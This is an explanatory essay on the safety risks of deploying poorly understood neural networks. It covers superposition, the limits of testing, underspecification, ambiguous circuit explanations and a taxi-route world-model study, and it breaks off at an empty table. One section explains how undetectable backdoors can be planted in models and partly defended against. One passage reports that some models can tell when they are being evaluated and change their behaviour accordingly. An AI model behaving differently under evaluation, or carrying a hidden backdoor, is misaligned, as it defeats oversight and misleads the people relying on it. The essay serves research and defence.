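# Deploying AI whose internal representations are poorly understood: the risks to safety and reliability, and the evidence on remedies

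## What it means that a network's internal representations are not understood

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Companies and public bodies use neural networks for credit scoring, medical diagnosis, hiring and driving, and the language models behind chatbots are neural networks too. Developers choose a design, training data and a score to improve, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings until the score is good enough, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. During training, the network forms internal representations, only some of which developers can interpret. These are patterns of numbers that stand for something, such as an object, a place or a topic, and that later layers use.

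Rudner and Toner (2021) argued in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that machine learning systems in high-stakes settings must be interpretable by the people who operate them, and that until this is possible the best option may be to stick with simpler models. Developers and their customers have mostly gone ahead with complex models anyway. Whether the lack of interpretability makes deployed systems less safe and reliable, and whether the proposed remedies help, are empirical questions.

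### Where the representations come from

Suppose a small network is being trained to sort photographs into those with a sailing boat and those without. Its weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs, start out random, and so do its answers. The training procedure feeds in a photograph that a person has labelled, compares the output with the label, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with many thousands of photographs. The procedure never specifies that the network should represent sails, hulls or water. If some pattern of numbers comes to stand for "sail", that is because it lowered the error. A pattern that stands for "water" will lower the error nearly as much if every boat in the training photographs was afloat.

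*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasted this with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, he said that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

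The usual term for this is "black box", which Rudner and Toner think is slightly wrong. Researchers understand the arithmetic and can look up every parameter value, but they can't link those millions or billions of values to anything a person cares about. For comparison, a linear model that predicts someone's salary from age and years of schooling multiplies each by one number and adds the results. Each number belongs to one named quantity, so a reader can tell at once which matters more, whereas a weight in a deep network connects one unnamed quantity to another.

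Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares studying a network's internals to reading a compiled computer program without its source code. The weights are like the program's instructions, and the values that flow through the network are like its memory. A reader can't tell what an instruction such as "y = x + 5" is for without knowing what x and y represent, and compiled programs carry no variable names. The reader also has to work out where each variable begins and ends in memory.

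### Tools for reading the numbers

An activation is the value that a neuron or a layer takes for one input. Neuron 12 of the boat network might be at 0.8 for one photograph and at 0 for the next. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to one property of the input or task, such as the presence of a sail. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts neuron 12 to one part neuron 30. Olah admits that a satisfying definition of "feature" is surprisingly hard to find. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Restricting features to properties people can articulate would exclude any that the network has learned but people have not.

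Suppose an engineer wants to find out whether the boat network uses sails to recognise boats. She can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, to tell apart the activations for photographs with and without sails. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about sails, but the network may not use it, since a probe detects only correlation. She therefore tries an intervention, deliberately changing an activation or weight to see whether the behaviour changes. The network still outputs "boat" when she sets the sail feature to zero but stops when she does the same to the water feature, which shows that it has been recognising the sea.

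A circuit is the set of connected components that carries out one behaviour, here the path from the water feature to the output "boat". The water is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The network will make mistakes when the engineer's users upload pictures from a boatyard in winter, where boats are stored out of the water. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs the network receives in use and those in training and testing.

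All this assumed she knew to look for sails and water. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for when nobody knows what to look for, is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries have no labels, so a person or another AI system looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and guesses what they share. The guess can be badly wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

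### Three features in two neurons

Researchers can sometimes understand a network's representations by examining its neurons one at a time and recording what each responds to. Often, however, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated to an observer. How often this happens, and how much better other tools do, is in dispute. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions that can interfere with one another.

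The smallest interesting case fits on a page. Let a layer of the photograph network have two neurons, each free to take positive or negative values, and let it carry three features: a sail, a dog's muzzle and a bicycle wheel. Two neurons span a flat plane, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

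- sail: (1, 0)
- muzzle: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wheel: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adding the products, and replacing any negative result with zero (ReLU). Any two different directions in the triangle have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature that is present lowers the reading of the other two by half its strength.

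| In the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sail reads | Muzzle reads | Wheel reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Muzzle | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sail and muzzle | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Faint sail (0.4) and muzzle | −0.1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present, because the cut-off removes the interference. When a photograph shows a dog on a boat, the readings for the muzzle and the sail both drop by half, and a faint sail is not detected at all. A photograph with all three objects produces the same activations as a photograph with none. Neither neuron can be interpreted alone, because the first rises for a sail and falls for a muzzle or a wheel, while the second rises for a muzzle and falls for a wheel.

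Training leads to this trade-off when collisions are rare. If each object appears independently in one photograph out of a hundred, two or more of them appear together in about three photographs out of ten thousand. A test set of a thousand photographs would then have roughly a three in four chance of containing no collision, in which case the network would score perfectly despite the fault.

Elhage and colleagues trained many such miniature networks. When features were common, the network represented only as many as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more of them. In two dimensions, five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. In another experiment, 40 neurons computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 features, so networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. *Superposition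 Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in toy models with 1,000 input features each, more frequent features tended to be better represented, and each feature was represented either at about full strength or at about zero. Features that are rare in the training data are therefore more likely to be missing from the network altogether.

These are tiny networks trained on made-up data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. They think superposition itself probably does, but that the neat polygons are less likely to. If superposition does carry over, it will be hard to show that a network contains no circuit for some harmful behaviour, because that would ideally involve checking a list of all its features, and overlapping directions make such a list hard to compile. Even a complete list might not be enough. In *A Toy Model of Interference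 Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that when features overlap, the connections between them also pick up spurious terms, and that separating these from the real connections may be the main obstacle to analysing a network as a whole. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

### Secret, too large, or without a name

People call a network opaque for reasons that have little to do with one another, and the cures differ accordingly.

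Secrecy is a separate problem from poor understanding. A hospital that buys a model for reading scans may receive only its outputs, and disclosure, by contract or by law, would fix that. A salary formula with two numbers can also be a trade secret, but it is easy to understand once disclosed. If a vendor publishes every weight of a deep network, the hospital still learns very little about how the network works.

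A model may be too large to follow even if each step is intelligible, because there are far too many steps. Olah is not very worried about size. When he wrote in 2022, the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but a compiled operating system is also enormous, and engineers often eventually understand such systems. More labour and better automation would help, though he warns against expecting short answers.

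A model is especially hard to understand when its concepts have no human name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and the general idea behind the move, if there was one, is still not understood. Small networks can be opaque too. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect. Complete access to a network does not help much either. Hewitt and colleagues observe that the weights are already an exact program of the network's behaviour, but nobody counts having them as understanding it. Biologists are in much the same position with the worm *C. elegans*, for which they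 have the full wiring diagram.

Hewitt and colleagues assume, rather than show, that machines and people use different concepts. One reply is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, since they already write text that people find natural. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite for systems that outperform people, because people have no words for abilities they don't yet have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports one encouraging experiment. Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, kept those that were absent from human games, and showed example positions to four leading grandmasters. All four improved on their baseline, which suggests that a concept without a name can still be teachable. However, the grandmasters were among the best players alive, and the method looked only for concepts of one simple mathematical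 form.

### From ignorance to harm

None of this would matter outside the laboratory if tests were enough. The case that they are not runs as follows.

1. Testers can try a network on only some of the inputs it could receive.
2. Use brings other inputs, some of them unlike anything in the test.
3. To predict what the network does with those, one has to know the mechanism that produces its outputs.
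4. Nobody knows enough of the mechanism, so some faults will show up first in use, where somebody acts on the output.

A network that takes images has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Even a black-and-white picture of only 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^236 forms. Nearly all of these are meaningless speckle, but the realistic pictures alone are still too many and too varied to try. Olah once thought that only realistic pictures counted, but he changed his mind because an arbitrary object could enter any real photograph from any side.

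Evidence from practice supports the second step. Benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI with over 100 expert contributors. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report on this "evaluation gap".

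The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is also the easiest to challenge. If the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs, an error rate measured on a sample carries over, and no one needs to examine the network's internals. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input in a stated set. People also trust doctors and pilots without knowing how their brains work, and Sharkey and colleagues remark that science has no mechanistic account of how a person writes a text. The best reply is that humans have long experience of how humans go wrong, and that a network can match human scores by quite different means. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. On that definition, people who don't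 understand a network lack one way of predicting its behaviour, and how far the other ways reach has to be investigated.

The fourth step can fail too, if a safeguard catches the bad output before anybody acts on it.

### Four routes to failure

The claim that a network is not understood is too vague to test. Poor understanding could lead to failure in at least four distinct ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

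The network may rely on a shortcut. Rudner and Toner describe an image classifier that identified a sailboat partly from the ocean around it. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants more by texture than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Ordinary tests miss a shortcut whenever the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

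A network may represent something correctly but use that representation unreliably. In this case, a probe easily finds the network's representation of the sail, but the later layers fail to use it on some inputs. The faint sail next to the dog is a small example. It is harder to establish whether deployed networks fail in this way than whether they rely on shortcuts, because an outsider who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell whether the representation was missing or unused.

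A behaviour may appear only under rare conditions, whether someone planted it or training produced it by accident. Until those conditions arise, the network behaves well. The most worrying case is a behaviour that appears only when the network is not being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same expert survey, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

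Finally, a fault may be obvious even though nobody can diagnose or repair it. A programmer can trace a bug to a line of code, but Amodei writes that when a generative system errs, developers have no idea, at a precise level, why. They can add boatyard photographs to the training data, retrain the network, and see fewer errors on such photographs. But they still don't know whether the network now recognises boats or has also learned to use gravel and scaffolding as cues.

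Different kinds of evidence bear on each of these. Theory can establish how much confidence a run of clean tests justifies, and under what assumptions. Experiments on networks whose correct internal map is known in advance let researchers distinguish a bad representation from a good one used badly, which is nearly impossible with a network in use at a hospital. Researchers can also plant flaws and count how often an interpretability tool finds them, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training. Measurements on ordinary networks show how much is not understood, but not whether this causes harm. Evidence of harm has to come from studies of deployed systems and incident reports. These seldom examine the network's internals, so a failure that seems to result from poor understanding may instead come from bad data or an inattentive operator. Surveys record what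 firms and clinicians believe and do. Trials of interpretable architectures, proofs and protective engineering come closest to showing buyers how much risk a remedy removes and at what cost.

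## Theory: what test results alone can establish

### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a network fails on each input with probability p, and a developer tests it on n independent inputs. The network passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), starts from the same formula.

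If p is large, a clean run is unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value not rejected satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the network fails at most 3 times in 10,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that rate allows up to 300 failures a day.

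| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate may be anywhere below the bound, including zero. The bound is valid only if the tests are independent. Ten thousand frames from a hundred video clips may provide little more evidence than a hundred independent tests, which would put the bound at 3%. A developer who finds ten failures, retrains the network until they disappear and runs the same tests again can't apply the formula to the second run, because she has fitted the network to the tests.

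Above all, the test inputs must come from the same source as the inputs in use. Suppose the boat network passes 10,000 tests without a failure, but the test photographs include no boatyards. If 1% of users' photographs show a boatyard in winter and the network gets half of those wrong, it fails on boatyards alone 5,000 times in a million uses, although the developer calculated an upper limit of 300 failures in total. In general, if a share s of the inputs in use are of a kind missing from the tests, and the network fails on a fraction q of them and a fraction p of the rest, the overall failure rate is (1 − s)p + sq. More clean tests without that kind of input lower the upper bound on p but give no information about q.

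A developer can still bound the failure rate if she knows how large the shift is. If no kind of input is more than five times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most five times as high, so the bound becomes 15 in 10,000. But this works only if the tests sampled every kind of input at least occasionally, and her tests never included a boatyard.

### Failure rates too low to measure

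Even without any shift, testing can't show that a system meets the failure rates that some industries require. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement like those for aircraft control, where the probability of failure over a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours, so an engineer testing one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait is still 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

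Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help enough. In data on one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after engineers removed one bug to 0.0008 after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote looks more promising. If each program fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion inputs. But someone would have to show that the failures are independent, and rare joint failures take as long to observe as any other rare failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together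 much more often than independence would predict. Three networks trained on the same harbour photographs could easily make the same mistake about boatyards.

Littlewood agrees in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling the reliability that engineers can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

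Butler and Finelli had hand-written software in mind, but their testing arithmetic treats a program as a black box, so it applies equally well to a neural network. How much it matters depends on the use, since few neural networks have to meet a one-in-a-billion requirement. Testing also becomes more manageable when a system receives its inputs slowly and a computer can test it quickly. For a system that handles one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli calculate 16 days of testing. That is still some 14 million tests, each of which needs a known right answer, and a radiologist checking chest X-rays, for example, can't supply ten answers a second.

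### Equal scores, different networks

A developer can't tell from a good test score which of many possible networks training has produced. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

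They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only that difference. With made-up values, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, as do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. A fitting program could return either pair, depending on the values it starts from.

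To see whether neural networks behave like this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting weights and other chance events in training. Their scores on the ordinary test were nearly identical, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues then ran stress tests, which use inputs altered in ways that might occur in practice. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered images.

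The variation between the 50 copies is more informative than the overall fall in performance. The same data and code produced networks with different weaknesses. If the training photographs had simply rewarded the wrong cue, all the copies should have gone wrong in much the same way. The amount of variation differed a lot between tests, though, and when the researchers altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

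The same thing happened with a network for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten copies differed only in the random starting point of their last training stage, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on images from the four familiar types. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the familiar types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the fifth. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but the researchers calculated that sampling error was unlikely to explain the larger variation.

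So a hospital that has carefully tested one copy can't assume the result holds for a copy that its vendor has retrained, even if the code, the data and the headline score are identical. Stress tests did find the differences without anyone looking inside these networks, and a developer could train 50 copies and keep the one that does best on such tests. But she has to think of pixelation, or of the fifth camera, beforehand. Disagreement between copies may reveal some shifts that she hasn't thought of. On average, two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary test photographs and about 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. This method fails if every copy has learned the same shortcut.

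### Many explanations of one small network

If test scores don't establish what a network will do elsewhere, the next step is to look for its mechanism, but studying the network from outside may not be enough to identify it. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues, without experiments, that different internal mechanisms can respond identically to every change an outsider makes to the observable quantities. A researcher with full access can also intervene on the internals, in the hope of ruling out all but one explanation.

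In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on a network small enough for an exhaustive search. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A common way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what the parts do. In one study of a tiny network that computed XOR, researchers tested each candidate circuit by removing everything outside it and running what remained. They found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations, such as AND or OR, that fitted each neuron's activations. On average, there were 535.8 valid ways to assign operations to a circuit's neurons, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

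Researchers also work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. To check whether the network implements an algorithm, researchers change one of the algorithm's intermediate steps, make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and see whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed this check perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

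Most of these explanations are incompatible, since they name different steps or place the same step in different neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left less of the network unused.

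*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how such ambiguity can arise with just two neurons. To adapt its example to the boat network, suppose two neurons both detect water and either is enough for the output "boat". One analyst can reproduce the network's behaviour exactly by keeping only the first neuron, and another by keeping only the second. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between them, because each consists of one neuron. An engineer who switches off one neuron to test whether the network uses water will see no change and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

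In this example, a better check resolves the dispute. Switching on the second neuron for a picture without water makes the network output "boat", which the first analyst's explanation can't account for. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from weak checks. But the 159 perfect matches in the XOR network had already passed a test that intervened on the internals, so stronger checks don't always leave only one explanation.

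Perhaps nobody should have expected a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction. That is true, but Méloux and colleagues still found conflicting explanations when they held the simplification strategy fixed. They also suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need the one true explanation, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and predict the same results. This is a good answer as long as the explanations do predict the same results, but two that agree on every tested input may disagree on untested ones, which are the inputs of interest for safety.

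The problem seems to persist in networks larger than the toy XOR ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique explanations in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Explanations of larger networks are also less exact. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Ranking candidate circuits is unreliable too. In one pool of automatically discovered circuits, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the usual score ranked the worse circuit higher in 24% or 46% of comparisons, depending on what the researchers substituted for the parts they had switched off.

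Anyone who offers a single explanation as evidence should therefore say how many others would have passed the same checks. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this could matter for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The test case was GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the well-studied task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, using only settings from published software, then used a fixed program to turn each resulting circuit into a statement that a company might file.

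Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers of the network, and the next most common to the late layers. Standardising the most influential choice lowered the rate of disagreement only to 59%. The rate was still 27% when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered most. The circuits' effects were practically uncorrelated in this study, which counts against the idea that they look different but do the same job.

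The circuits did agree more often than random ones of the same size, so they carry some information. The study covers one old model and one task, and Mahale claims nothing about larger systems. The proposed standard is still useful. Under it, an explanation counts as evidence only if a large majority of defensible analyses yield the same statement. The most common statement in the study reached 41%, below the loosest threshold of 80%.

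### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

So far, this section has assumed that nobody is trying to deceive the tester. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a network for loan decisions. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that lets anyone with a secret key get the answer they want by changing an application very slightly. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test will find the backdoor.

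The theorem's reach depends on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can add a backdoor to any network, and no one without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of online commerce also relies on. If the bank also has every weight and all the training data, the proof covers only certain simple training methods, and it further assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. The theorem doesn't rule out detection by a tester with unlimited computing time.

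The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary applications, on which the network almost never misbehaves, but it doesn't cover applications from people with the key. A little further training by the bank may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some of these backdoors survive it. The theorem also limits efficient methods of proving a network robust, because a method that reliably approved clean networks would distinguish them from backdoored ones.

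All this requires a dishonest trainer with a lot of control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that someone who plants a behaviour only by tampering with the training data can't reach this level of concealment, because the network then has to learn the trigger from examples, which limits how complex the trigger can be. The theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviours by accident.

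Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, much as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. Their simplest example is a program for modular (clock-face) arithmetic that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs.

Suppose the clock has 100 hours and the user wants 23 + 45. She picks a random number, say 61, and uses the program to compute 23 + 61, which is 84, and 45 − 61, which is also 84 on this clock. She then uses it to add the two results. The 61 cancels out and leaves 68, the right answer, although she never entered 23 + 45. The program gets all three calculations right about 61% of the time, so if she repeats the procedure with many new random numbers, the majority answer is almost certainly right, even if she doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

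The trick works because addition has a known structure. For networks, the proofs require the correct answers to follow, at least approximately, a simple rule such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. There is no obvious reason to expect correct readings of chest X-rays to follow such a rule. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems. The buyer can use the defence without access to the network's internals, but has to know a good deal about the task.

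### Possible, but how common?

Theory doesn't show how often these problems occur. A network whose failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 may never fail. The backdoor theorem proves that a dishonest company could hide a behaviour in a network, not that any company has done so. A thousand valid explanations of one network may or may not lead to the same predictions about future inputs. To find out, researchers have to examine trained networks. The easiest to judge are those for which they already know the correct internal map, such as networks trained on street routes.

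## Experiments on networks whose correct internal map is known

Networks trained on street routes are comparatively easy to check because the correct map is known. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on rides through Manhattan and concluded from their behaviour that none had recovered the street plan. About two years later, other researchers examined the activations of one of these networks and found a largely correct map in them.

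### Learning Manhattan from taxi rides

New York City's taxi commission releases the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues placed these points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and generated the routes themselves. One set of rides took the shortest routes, a second took the shortest routes after they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third took random routes. They wrote each ride as a line of text containing the origin, the destination, compass directions such as "N NW E", and an end marker.

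A separate transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, was trained on each set of rides to predict the next direction, without being given the map. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 91 million rides.

All three networks did well on the usual tests. For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were ones a taxi could drive, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, meaning a street led that way. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

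But a high rate of legal moves can mean very little. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has room. A guesser that knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

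A blind guess is less likely to be legal on the Manhattan map, where an intersection has about two exits on average, out of eight compass directions. Such a guess would be legal roughly 27% of the time, so a network that is right almost every time must have learned something about the streets. But checking one turn at a time is a weak test of whether the network has learned the whole map, so Vafa and colleagues devised two tests that go beyond the next turn.

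Their compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same streets are available from there, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether the network still gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The random-walk network passed half the time, the shortest-path network 10% of the time and the traffic network 5%. When they checked only one move ahead, the random-walk network scored 100%.

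The distinction test measures whether the network, given two routes that lead to different situations, allows the continuations that are possible in one situation but not in the other. The random-walk network found nearly all of these continuations, while the shortest-path network found 20%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They sampled 6,400 trips and had an algorithm draw the streets, using real ones wherever it could and inventing one only when a route required it. The result included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. They then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these altered routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they ruled out the possibility that the network had the right map and only made occasional mistakes.

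Finally, they forced detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. With one turn in a hundred replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and with one in ten replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk network was much less affected. Its share was 97% with half the turns replaced and 74% with three in four replaced. The latter figure was 51% when each replacement was the legal turn the network rated least likely instead of a random one.

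### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of this sturdier network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits by the taxi and subtracted the average over all positions. The resulting direction served as that intersection's feature. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they found the intersection whose direction most closely matched the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

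As with the sails in the photograph network, finding the information doesn't prove that the network uses it. Beckmann and colleagues therefore tested whether editing the taxi's position in the activations would change the network's next turn. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature from the activations and added the other's. If the network uses these features, it should choose the turn that would be right from the new position. In a comparison on 200 scenes, it did so 93% of the time, against 0% without the edit and 8% when they used features of random intersections. For 94% of all testable intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes.

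The network also represented the streets, though less completely. The researchers could read an intersection's exact set of legal moves from its feature alone in 99.4% of cases. They also trained a probe for each compass direction to predict where a move in that direction leads. The probes were right 89% of the time at intersections left out of their training. The errors may reflect gaps in the network's map or limits of the probes.

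The network stores all this in superposition, the overlapping arrangement of the sail, muzzle and wheel. It has features for 4,516 intersections, but 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 of the layer's 1,600 dimensions. An intersection's feature is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's. Intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar features. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next move will usually still be legal.

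The network has one mechanism for choosing legal turns and a separate one for heading toward the destination. Beckmann and colleagues call the second a goal compass. It consists of two dimensions in the activations that represent the direction of the destination. When they set it to north, the taxi headed north. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but the share of trips that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23% among those that started 18 to 32 moves away.

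### How a good map produces illegal turns

If the map is this good, something else must cause the bad routes, and Beckmann and colleagues traced them to the signal that marks the taxi's current position.

The network computes its position mostly from the positions it computed over the last several moves. On the test rides used to draw the strange map, the origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Many test rides therefore reached states that almost never occurred in training, with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go. These states made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of test rides, but 57% of the illegal moves happened in them. The position signal is much weaker in these states, and the noise, which is activity in the position dimensions that doesn't correspond to the true intersection, grows as a ride gets longer.

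This is dangerous when features overlap. If the signal for the true intersection has strength s, another intersection's feature registers s times the cosine of the angle between the two, plus any noise in its direction. At a cosine of 0.65, which is typical of the mildest mix-ups, a healthy signal of about 500 registers as 325 on the wrong intersection, so noise would have to add another 175 to close the gap. The gap shrinks to 126 if the signal drops to 360, and to 85 if it drops to 244. Noise along a typical direction was about 56 in the mild cases, but there are many other intersections, so the noise is sometimes large enough to close the gap for one of them.

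Most mix-ups are harmless, because the two intersections have the same exits and the network recovers its position from earlier moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the harmful ones into four kinds and tested repairs on each. One repair removed all the noise from the position dimensions without changing the true signal.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal-move probability removed by clearing the noise |
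|---|---|---|---|
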